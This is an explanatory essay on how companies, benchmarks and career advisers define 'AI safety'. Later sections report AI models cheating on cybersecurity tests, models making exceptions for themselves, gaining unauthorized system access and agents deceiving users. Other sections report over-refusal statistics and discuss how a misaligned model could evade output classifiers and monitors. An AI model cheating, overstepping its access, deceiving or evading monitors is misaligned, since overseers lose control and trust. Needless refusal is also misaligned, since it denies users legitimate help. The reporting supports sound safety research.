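In 2018 Jen Gennai, who had led user research in Google's trust and safety department, founded the company's Responsible Innovation team to check products against its AI Principles. The team drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. LaMDA's developers later derived their safety rules from the AI Principles.

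A Google spokesman told *Wired* that 90% of Gennai's team had moved to trust and safety (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a wider reshuffle to staff in *Building for our AI future*. Google Research's responsible AI teams would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". "Other responsibility teams", presumably including Gennai's, had already moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing AI.

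The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024) reported that Google was cutting trust and safety jobs while asking some of that staff to work weekends testing Gemini, whose image generator had just embarrassed the company. The cuts spared the people who worked directly on Gemini. One manager emailed staff asking for volunteers to stand by for "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics".

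Responsible Innovation had worked on fairness and human rights, not catastrophe, so this change did not fold work on catastrophic risk into content moderation, though it can look that way from a distance. Google's specialists in existential risk were at DeepMind, and their numbers were growing.

### What DeepMind asks of its safety staff

In February 2024 DeepMind announced an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. According to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024), it combined existing teams and covered misinformation and bias in current models as well as the safety of artificial general intelligence.

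Google DeepMind kept the two kinds of safety in separate teams within one organization. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the organization, led by Anca Dragan, as having three parts. Gemini Safety did safety training for the current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on models that serve people with differing values. AGI Safety and Alignment was DeepMind's main team for technical work on existential risk. That team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, to between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted.

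Some of the AGI team's research has no counterpart in content moderation. Its members study how people could supervise an AI system whose knowledge exceeds theirs, and what happens inside a neural network. The team's Frontier Safety group tests models for dangerous abilities and wrote Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy comparable to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Shah and colleagues conceded to critics that the framework contained no commitments, but thought the tests on Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. Although the AGI team specialises in existential risk, Frontier Safety had so far concentrated on misuse by people, and was just starting to work on models that act against their developers' wishes.

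DeepMind's job advertisements from 2026 show what each kind of work requires. In March it advertised in Zurich for a *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, whose team is responsible for the "safety and fairness behavior" of the latest Gemini models. The scientist trains the models further after their initial training, makes them harder to trick and designs tests for gaps in their behavior. The work is used in the Gemini app, Google Search and the service through which other companies use the model. Applicants need a doctorate or equivalent experience and a substantial record in this later training. Experience in safety, fairness or alignment helps but is not required.

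In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah say the AGI team aims to reduce existential risks and concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of DeepMind does. They want good engineers, but also people who accept that AGI might come soon and might threaten humanity's existence. They ask applicants whose careers don't already show this to explain why they want to change direction. They say the team agrees on this premise but disagrees a good deal about details and plans.

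A capable engineer who found talk of extinction silly could therefore do well in Gemini Safety but would probably not get into the AGI team. Farquhar and Shah admit that the AGI team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to useful work on present ones.

A third kind of job falls between these. In April 2026 DeepMind sought a *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* to defend Gemini against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Most of these dangers belong to catastrophic-risk safety. But the duties would suit an engineer from a platform company: training the model to behave safely, logging and monitoring its use, and checking that the defenses don't get in the way of legitimate users. DeepMind required five years of software development and three years of testing, maintaining or launching software products.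 It preferred but did not require experience in safety and alignment.

### The move to global affairs

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 people who work on "AI responsibility" out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave early September as the date. Its headline called the "responsibility" team an "AI safety team", which was fair in either sense of the term. According to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the newspaper's report by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically.

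Some of the staff feared for their independence. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to look for. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Google replied publicly that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

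In 2024 Pichai had moved responsibility staff into DeepMind to be near the models. Two years later the staff were making the same argument for staying there, and Google had given them no reason to think it no longer held. OpenAI had done the opposite a month earlier, putting its safety teams under research. DeepMind had advertised in April for its own engineers to work on weapons risks, so Google's defenses probably don't depend on this one team, but a lobbying division is still an odd place to put people whose findings might delay a product.

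### Safeguards, also known as trust and safety

Anthropic advertises jobs for a *Software Engineer, Safeguards* and a *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* under a department called "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". The engineers build systems that monitor models, prevent misuse and protect users' well-being. The name in parentheses is probably the older one, kept so that trust and safety workers recognize the job. By August 2025, Anthropic was calling the department just "Safeguards" in its public description, *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

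The work described there is recognizably trust and safety. The department writes the rules for using Claude, including those on child safety, elections and cybersecurity. It compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, blocks fraudulent accounts and bans the worst offenders. Before the 2024 American election, staff worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information, then added a banner that sent people to a reliable source. ThroughLine, a crisis-support organization, advised on how Claude should respond to someone who mentions self-harm, since Anthropic did not want it simply to refuse.

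The same department tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the department's investigators, who look into serious misuse, try to identify who is behind it and close the accounts involved. Anthropic sorts possible harms by type (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to a person's autonomy) and considers their likelihood and scale. Safeguards uses some of the same staff and software to deal with spam and nerve gas.

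Trust and safety remains a distinct occupation at Anthropic, and people can do it well without a view on superintelligence. In July 2026 the company advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety*. A *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* manages age checks and enforcement on child safety, mental health, abuse and exploitation. Comparable enforcement jobs call for several years' experience in trust and safety, content moderation or a related field.

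Dave Orr, who had been one of the four leaders of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead its Safeguards department. Orr posted a recruiting notice, *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, on a forum where many readers worry about extinction. Orr wrote of being "really worried about the world" as AI grows more powerful, but the job concerned "present day and near future harms", and Orr told machine-learning specialists that they needed no experience in safety.

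Another team at Anthropic, Alignment Science, does alignment research, studying whether the model itself can be trusted. A small group close to both teams, the Safeguards Research Team, started in 2025. Anthropic said it would study subjects including resistance to jailbreaks, automated attacks on Anthropic's own defenses, and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". It would work closely with the people who run the moderation systems, so that it could test ideas on real traffic and learn quickly whether they worked. Its first leader, Mrinank Sharma, has since left the company and warned that AI is developing faster than people can control it.

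A trust and safety department at Anthropic took on part of the work of preventing catastrophe. Journalists usually describe nearly the reverse.

### A content filter against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires tighter protection as models become more capable. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that Anthropic's defenses meet the required standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders can check only part of the argument, because the public version leaves out proprietary details and anything that might help an attacker.

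A main part of the defense was the moderation classifier. Facebook researchers had used one in 2020 to stop a chatbot from insulting people, and OpenAI used several to enforce its content rules on GPT-4. Anthropic's version, the *constitutional classifier*, begins with a written list of what is allowed and forbidden within a dangerous subject. A language model turns the list into a large number of examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user writes. Another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Orr reported that such classifiers, together with probes, ran on every turn of every conversation with Opus. (A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity.)

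Anthropic's narrow aim is to keep Claude from giving real help to someone making a weapon, while still letting it answer students and scientists who ask about biology for ordinary reasons. A biology question can come from a nurse or a terrorist, so the text alone may not be enough to judge it. Orr wrote that the team therefore has to consider the prompt, the response and signs from the user's account together. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

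In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers on an earlier Claude model. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more per thousand conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack by people competing for rewards, but it refused far too many harmless questions.

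The company made these measurements itself, and machine-written attacks may be easier to stop than those of a patient expert. The same miss rate also matters more for some harms than for others. A spam filter that misses one message in 20 is good, because no single message matters much. But someone trying to build a biological weapon can keep trying to get past the classifier, and one useful answer might be enough. The classifier is still useful, but this is a reason to combine it with account bans and investigations.

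This is the best evidence against sharply separating content safety from catastrophic-risk safety. If Anthropic is right about the danger, people who had learned to write content rules, train filters and catch repeat offenders were working to prevent one of the worst outcomes the catastrophic-risk community had described. The quality of the filter mattered more than whether its builders knew the arguments about superintelligence.

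### Does the work help against a misaligned model?

Readers of Orr's post disagreed about the value of the work. One argued that preventing misuse of Claude does much less to avert catastrophe than work on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), because misuse is a smaller danger and closer to being solved. Anthropic's filters also cannot prevent misuse of other companies' models, or of stolen or openly published models, which an attacker can run without any filter. The reader estimated that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

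Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important, but answered that companies copy each other's precautions, and that Anthropic's had influenced Orr while at DeepMind. Anthropic also planned to keep publishing its methods. Another reader thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and perhaps the politics of getting a company to adopt them, might also help with misalignment. This reader thought much could plausibly carry over, especially for someone who deliberately aimed for this, but still advised people worried about misalignment to choose Alignment Science by default.

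Some content moderation methods do carry over to monitoring AI systems, as OpenAI's 2026 monitoring of its own agents shows. Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a similar monitor for advanced AI, which would check a system's actions and, when it couldn't tell whether an action was safe, block it or flag it for review. Anthropic's Safeguards team monitors users who let Claude operate a computer by summarizing single interactions and then summarizing the summaries, which can reveal a pattern that no single step would. Anthropic developed this method to catch people running influence campaigns and other large-scale misuse, but it also looks useful for catching an agent that spreads a harmful plan over many innocent-looking steps.

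A filter that reads a model's answers has two advantages against a human attacker that it may lose against a misaligned model. First, the harm is in the text. Detailed instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever the model was trying to do when it wrote them. A misaligned model might instead do harm through an action such as copying a file, which is harmless or criminal depending on who gave permission, so a classifier trained on forbidden subjects would have little to recognize. Second, the model helps stop the attacker. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse, so an attacker has to get past both Claude and the classifier. If Claude were trying to evade the classifier, only the classifier would remain, and Claude could act without putting anything incriminating in its answer.

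On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It later said it planned an independent review with METR, a research group that tests AI models. The incidents don't establish that Claude had aims of its own, but they show a kind of harm that comes from a model's actions and that a perfect filter on its answers about weapons would not have prevented.

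DeepMind had already drawn a similar conclusion about its methods in June 2026, when it advertised for a *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) to "rethink how safety is trained into models". It called output filtering, refusal training and policy guardrails "surface-level" methods designed for single exchanges, and said they were insufficient for agents that plan and act over long periods. The scientist would work in Gemini Safety but collaborate closely with the AGI Safety team to turn alignment research into training that Google could use in its products. DeepMind now expected its content-safety team to need the AGI Safety team's research, at least for agents.

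The AGI team expects to depend more on monitoring. Farquhar and Shah thought that measures for *control*, which limit the damage a model can do even if its developers have failed to align it, would soon become "load-bearing". Alignment was still the only approach they knew of that might keep working as models become much more capable. Much of their control research had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and they were now preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

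## What researchers and companies measure as safety

A company that wants to report how safe its model is needs a number, so it must decide which behavior counts as unsafe. Researchers have mostly scored what a chatbot writes in reply to a person, so the results mainly measure content safety, with some questions about weapons. Tests of what an AI agent does are newer.

### Prompts, a judge and a refusal rate

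To build a typical safety benchmark, researchers write a list of harmful prompts, such as requests for bomb recipes. They send each prompt to the model, and a judge, which may be a person or another language model, decides whether the reply breaks the rules. The researchers then report the share of prompts the model refused, or the share that produced a forbidden answer.

Suppose a test uses a list of 100 harmful prompts. Model A refuses 96 of them, so its refusal rate is 96%. Model B refuses every prompt it gets, harmful or not, so it scores 100% and ranks as the safer model. If the test also includes 100 harmless prompts, which a model should answer, and Model A wrongly refuses three of them, it handles 193 of the 200 prompts correctly, or 96.5%. Model B handles 100 correctly, or 50%.

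Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to test for this kind of over-refusal, noting that a model like B would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones in ten ways. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others use figures of speech, mention violence in a video game, or ask for the definition of a crime. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing a few words in the safe ones, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that obeyed every request would get a perfect score.

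Three of the researchers sorted the replies by hand into answers, full refusals and partial refusals, in which a model objects but also helps. They tested two of the models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
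| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Even without its system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 refused to help someone beat a partner at checkers, on the grounds that strategies for beating people are inappropriate. Mistral 7B without a system prompt refused the fewest safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe ones than any other model. GPT-4 had the best balance. It refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, and most of its full refusals of safe ones concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

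Röttger and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that the models were reacting more to particular words than to the meaning of a request. Meta dropped Llama 2's system prompt after this and other criticism. The study tested 2023 models on single English sentences, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But companies still have to measure unnecessary refusals, as Anthropic did when it counted how many more its weapons classifiers caused.

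### Twelve hazards

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe an attempt to set one standard for the whole industry. Its publisher, MLCommons, is a non-profit association that grew out of a project to compare the speed of machine-learning systems. Contributors included staff from Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. They agreed on 12 categories of hazardous content:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive).
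- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter in some products but not others: sexual content, and specialized advice on elections, money, health or law.

None of the categories covers a model that pursues its own aims. Ghosh and colleagues say they designed the list to sort hazardous text, not to estimate the risk of actual harm.

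MLCommons commissioned 24,000 prompts, half for developers to practice on and half for official grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category. A group of language models judges the replies, and MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses so that developers cannot tune their products to them. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules. No model had earned the top grade, Excellent, when the paper came out. It requires a score of 0.1% or less, or at most 12 bad replies out of 12,000.

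The other grades depend on a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two results. If the reference broke the rules in 240 replies, a model that broke them in 120 or fewer would get Very Good, one with 121 to 359 Good, one with 360 to 719 Fair, and one with 720 or more Poor.

Since only violations count, a model that refused everything should get Excellent. The overall grade also gives every violation the same weight. A model whose 12 violations all contained usable instructions for nerve gas would get the same overall grade as one that defamed 12 celebrities, although the first model's weapons grade would be lower. LaMDA's safety score had the same weakness in 2022. On medical and legal questions, a disclaimer is enough to pass, and the judges do not check whether the advice is true.

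Ghosh and colleagues list many of the benchmark's limits themselves. The benchmark covers one prompt and one reply at a time, reflects American norms, and leaves out bias. The judges rarely miss a violation but often flag acceptable replies. The prompts imitate naive users and people who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers. In a related trial, the company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade therefore means that a model resists ordinary bad requests, which is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its website, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined terrorist.

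### What 144 datasets cover

AILuminate is one benchmark among many. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Nine were published in 2020 or earlier, 16 in 2021 and 17 in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the annual number rose to 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

The team sorted the datasets by purpose. Fifty-three covered several aspects of safety, 33 measured social bias, 25 each covered one narrow problem, and 23 dealt with moral values and opinions. The remaining ten included material for building moderation systems. Of the 25 datasets published up to 2021, 14 measured social bias.

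These groups do not separate content safety from catastrophic-risk safety. The review counts everything from toxic language to power-seeking as safety, and a single broad dataset can contain both, so the counts don't measure what share of the work concerned catastrophe. They do show that the people who make these datasets treat "safety" as one field with many parts.

The review also counted datasets by their authors' employers. Among companies, Meta had 13, Anthropic nine, Microsoft seven, Google six and Alibaba four. These counts are a poor guide to how much safety research each company does, because the review included only text datasets that anyone can download. It left out datasets of images, audio and computer code, alignment research that released no dataset, and tests that companies keep private.

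Developers often rely on those private tests. Röttger and colleagues examined the release documents of 29 leading models as of July 2024. For 13 of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the strongest, the documents reported no safety results. Eleven of the other 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data. The most popular open dataset was TruthfulQA, which appeared in eight of the releases. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, and companies often presented it as a test of ability rather than safety.

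### When a safety score follows capability

Safetywashing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little to reduce the risks it claims to address. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigated one way this can happen. A company trains a more capable model, its score on a "safety" benchmark rises as a side effect, and the company announces progress on safety. There was good reason to treat one such benchmark, TruthfulQA, as a test of ability.

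The team, mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled test scores, each multiplied by that test's weight. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' test scores.

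They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safety scores set so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with each other by 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that figure is hard to tell apart from another capability test. The team treated correlations under 40% as low.

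| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
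| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting trick prompts | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. The results of carefully designed benchmarks were sometimes still misused. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a set of ambiguous questions and a comparison set with clear answers. Only the comparison set tracked capability, with a correlation of 76.8%, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited results from it as evidence of safety.

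In these results, content moderation benchmarks were generally better measures of safety than those closest to the catastrophic-risk community's own research, though both groups included useful and misleading ones. Resistance to jailbreaks did not simply improve with capability, and neither did most measures of bias. Scores did rise with capability on MT-Bench, a standard measure of alignment, and on QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers used to study scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. WMDP, which concerns mass-casualty weapons, was an exception, since more capable models did worse on it.

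Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and they did not cover areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency and hidden behavior planted in a model. A correlation across models also does not explain why the scores rise together. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models may also do the most safety training. MT-Bench is a weak measure of alignment, because people can like the answers of a model that would pursue other aims if it got the chance. Ren and colleagues could reply that this weakness supports their complaint about how laboratories were measuring alignment.

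The models also dated from mid-2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. The team recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods changed.

### Three senses of "AI safety"

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) identifies at least three senses of "AI safety" in the literature it reviews. *Content safety* concerns material such as hateful, sexual, extremist or false content. *Adversarial safety* concerns whether someone can get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Agentic safety* concerns whether someone can get a model with access to tools to commit fraud, leak private data or do similar harm. None of these definitions mentions human extinction or a system that escapes human control.

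Their study, from August 2026, covers content and adversarial safety. To compare "AI safety" datasets, they sorted harms into six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They adapted these categories from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a group for people who police online platforms.

Developers often say they have tested a model in a dozen or more languages. Onuoha and colleagues checked such claims one language at a time. They examined 25 "slices" of 20 datasets, where each slice was one dataset's material in one language. Seven slices were in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice they filled in 31 fields, including who wrote the text, whether native speakers had reviewed it, and whether the downloaded data matched the paper.

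The audited datasets often did not match their descriptions. One dataset's description listed 986 Hausa items, but only 300 had been released. A Swahili collection of 101,014 items combined three older collections, two of which the audit already listed separately. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any material on self-harm or sexual content that native speakers had written from scratch, although people often talk about both subjects indirectly, in ways that a translation may miss.

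One team used the same process of machine translation and review for Hausa and Swahili, and set 70 as the passing score for translation quality. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30. The Hausa ones fell short at 66.37, but the team released both.

Poor data may have consequences for users. In earlier research that Onuoha and colleagues cite, a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. A 2026 repeat of that work found that developers had largely stopped single-message attacks, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues think developers fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark. That explanation fits the results, but the results don't prove that missing data caused the remaining failures. The audit covers only three languages, and one person graded each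 slice.

They also describe a case in which the ambiguity could mislead readers. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to a careful test of fraud and data leaks by Swahili-speaking agents. A reader could conclude that somebody had checked the safety of AI in Swahili, although the test did not cover hate speech, self-harm or jailbreaks.

### How companies write about safety

Companies use the word "safety" more broadly in their public statements than in their benchmarks. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, examines 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and worked from the top 25 results for each company. The collection, completed by July 2025, had 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces,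 and nine help or research documents.

The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and leaves others out. Two of them developed a set of labels for themes and turns of phrase, and one then applied the labels to all the documents.

The risks in these documents range from toxic language and bias to biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. All three companies describe safety as a continuing process of testing, release, monitoring and correction. They compare AI with nuclear power and aviation. Google describes a robot that is told to remove visible dirt as fast as possible and hides it under the carpet, an example similar to the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*.

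De and colleagues are more critical of how the companies assign responsibility. In the documents, the companies say that they, users, governments and civil society must all help make AI safe, but rarely say who would be responsible for a particular harm. The companies welcome regulation provided it is limited, or "surgical" in Anthropic's word. By stressing that nobody can foresee every use of a model, they prepare the public for failures and present themselves as the experts best placed to handle them.

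This reading is plausible, but a company that genuinely could not predict how people would use its product would write much the same thing. The researchers started from a broad definition of safety that includes transparency, accountability and equal access, so weak accountability counted as a safety problem from the outset. They also did not count how many documents dealt with each kind of harm, so the study shows that companies put hate speech and catastrophe under one heading, but not which gets more attention.

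### Scoring what agents do

An agent can do serious harm without writing a forbidden sentence, so testers have begun to score agents' actions. A July 2026 study by AISI, the British government's AI institute, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The testers did not prompt any model to cheat. A language model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions and flagged violations. AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating it had identified by hand, and treats the totals as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some.

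Every model in a study by Britain's AISI tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions, then took them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI warned that more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they don't cheat more often.

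METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR rates each case by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and by what it did to hide this. Of the 44 cases so far, 25 involved both overreach and deception. A catalogue like this gives examples of what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often such incidents happen.

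These tests use the familiar format of a task list, a judge and a rate to measure part of the older concern about loss of control. They also make the judge's job harder, because testers have to specify in advance what the agent is allowed to do. A low rate of cheating means little unless the agent also gets its work done, since an agent that refused every task would never cheat.

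## Recruitment under a shared label

Many people who want to work on AI risk look for openings through 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and runs a job board for people who want to do good. The charity is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, and it counts an AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. By 2024 "safety" at OpenAI covered everything from alignment research to fighting fraud, so the charity had to decide which of the company's vacancies, if any, to list.

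### Should the board list OpenAI?

In mid-2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the board should list no OpenAI jobs. According to the post, OpenAI had given its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised, and had made departing staff sign agreements that stopped them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. The post also said that Helen Toner, a former director, had accused chief executive Sam Altman of misinforming the board of directors about safety procedures.

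The post accepted that some people might still do good at OpenAI, but they would need to understand what they were joining and be able to tell research that reduces existential risk from research that mostly improves the product. A public job board can't select for such people. The post called for removing even computer security jobs, to put pressure on the company, but acknowledged that this part of the case was weaker.

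The head of the job board conceded that OpenAI had been manipulative and that the charity no longer trusted it to put existential safety first, but replied that the board listed jobs to point people to roles in which they could do useful work or gain skills for later, not to endorse employers. Since the news about OpenAI broke a month earlier, the board had carried only the company's information security and direct safety roles. Its head argued that even a reckless company wants to stop thieves from copying its models, that the world is better off if it succeeds, and that safety researchers could do important work at OpenAI even if they had little power.

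This was a change of policy. As recently as February 2024, Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, had defended listing jobs outside safety, arguing that working at a leading laboratory could be the best career step for some readers.

One critic compared the new policy to advertising for an environmental manager at BP. The manager might clean up spills and protect workers, which could also improve the company's reputation and soften the regulation it faces. Another reader agreed that the comparison was fair but didn't think advertising the BP job was obviously wrong. The analogy fits content safety particularly well, because a chatbot that doesn't insult its users is easier to sell.

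Critics had better evidence for their claim that readers would take a listing as an endorsement. In an informal Twitter poll in or before 2023, 55% of 140 respondents said they hadn't known that the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant to build skills, and that this mattered. The respondents were self-selected and the question wasn't about kinds of safety, but the result suggests that many people didn't read the board's disclaimers. The charity reworded them after the 2024 dispute.

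The 80,000 Hours job board still lists OpenAI. It currently shows 28 open roles there, 39 at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, and marks each company "AI safety, policy & security roles only".

80,000 Hours' longer guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), recommends four kinds of work: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, writing company policies for releasing systems safely, and information security. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed. Content moderation is not on the list, so a trust and safety specialist would find little in the guide about whether moderating a chatbot was worth doing, although Anthropic's work on weapons shows that some trust and safety skills matter for catastrophic risk.

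### What a title tells an applicant

The head of the job board relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to decide which roles counted as safety work. Alignment Science was supposed to keep systems following human intent even when people could no longer directly supervise them, so its jobs qualified. Jobs in Preparedness also qualified because the team's description named catastrophic risks. Safety Systems was harder to classify because safety work there might blend into product work, and the charity considered being more selective about that team's roles. It had already declined to list some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work but might not be.

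The obvious objection was that 80,000 Hours was relying on OpenAI's own description of the jobs. In the discussion *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, one participant estimated about a 55% chance that an OpenAI "safety" role had much to do with existential safety, and perhaps a 25% chance that it did more good than harm to existential safety. Another replied that OpenAI obviously had many near-term safety jobs, that the job descriptions made this clear, and that calling them safety wasn't deceptive. The first participant then explained that the 55% was for jobs such as alignment researcher, and would have been higher for an explicit Superalignment role.

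A third view in the same exchange seems right to people who read job advertisements carefully: the word "safety" is weak evidence that a job concerns catastrophe, but the rest of the description is probably strong evidence. OpenAI's "AI Safety" engineer, for instance, was to build moderation systems, while Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a $325,000 OpenAI vacancy for a "Threat Modeler, Preparedness" to identify, model and forecast catastrophic risks.

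A description can be ambiguous too, since "alignment" can cover both research on controlling a superhuman system and work that makes today's chatbots follow instructions and sell better. The skeptic who gave the 55% figure pointed out that OpenAI's alignment advertisement also invited engineers to push the frontier of what language models could do.

The job may also change after the applicant takes it. One participant had heard of OpenAI staff being under heavy pressure to make their safety research useful for products, and could imagine someone being pushed into improving the company's content filters. Another thought this unlikely for the role in question, because a different team did most of the filtering and rarely talked to the Superalignment researchers. 80,000 Hours had heard of a related problem during hiring, with companies encouraging applicants for work on catastrophic risks to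 try out for other roles. It doesn't say how often this happened or at which companies.

Part of the disagreement was over what counted as a safety job. The harshest critic counted only roles in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than the model's abilities, and thought OpenAI almost certainly had none. A sincere alignment researcher could fail that test. Others asked only whether the researcher worked on catastrophic risk, whatever OpenAI later did with the results. An applicant could learn from a good job description whether a role met this looser standard, but would have to judge the company to apply the stricter one.

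### Who gets counted

The same ambiguity affects attempts to count the field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* counted about 400 people in 2022, 300 of them in technical work. Its author listed organizations, then went through everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on controlling advanced AI. This added about 80 people, including independent researchers and academics. An engineer who trained hate-speech classifiers would have had little reason to post there.

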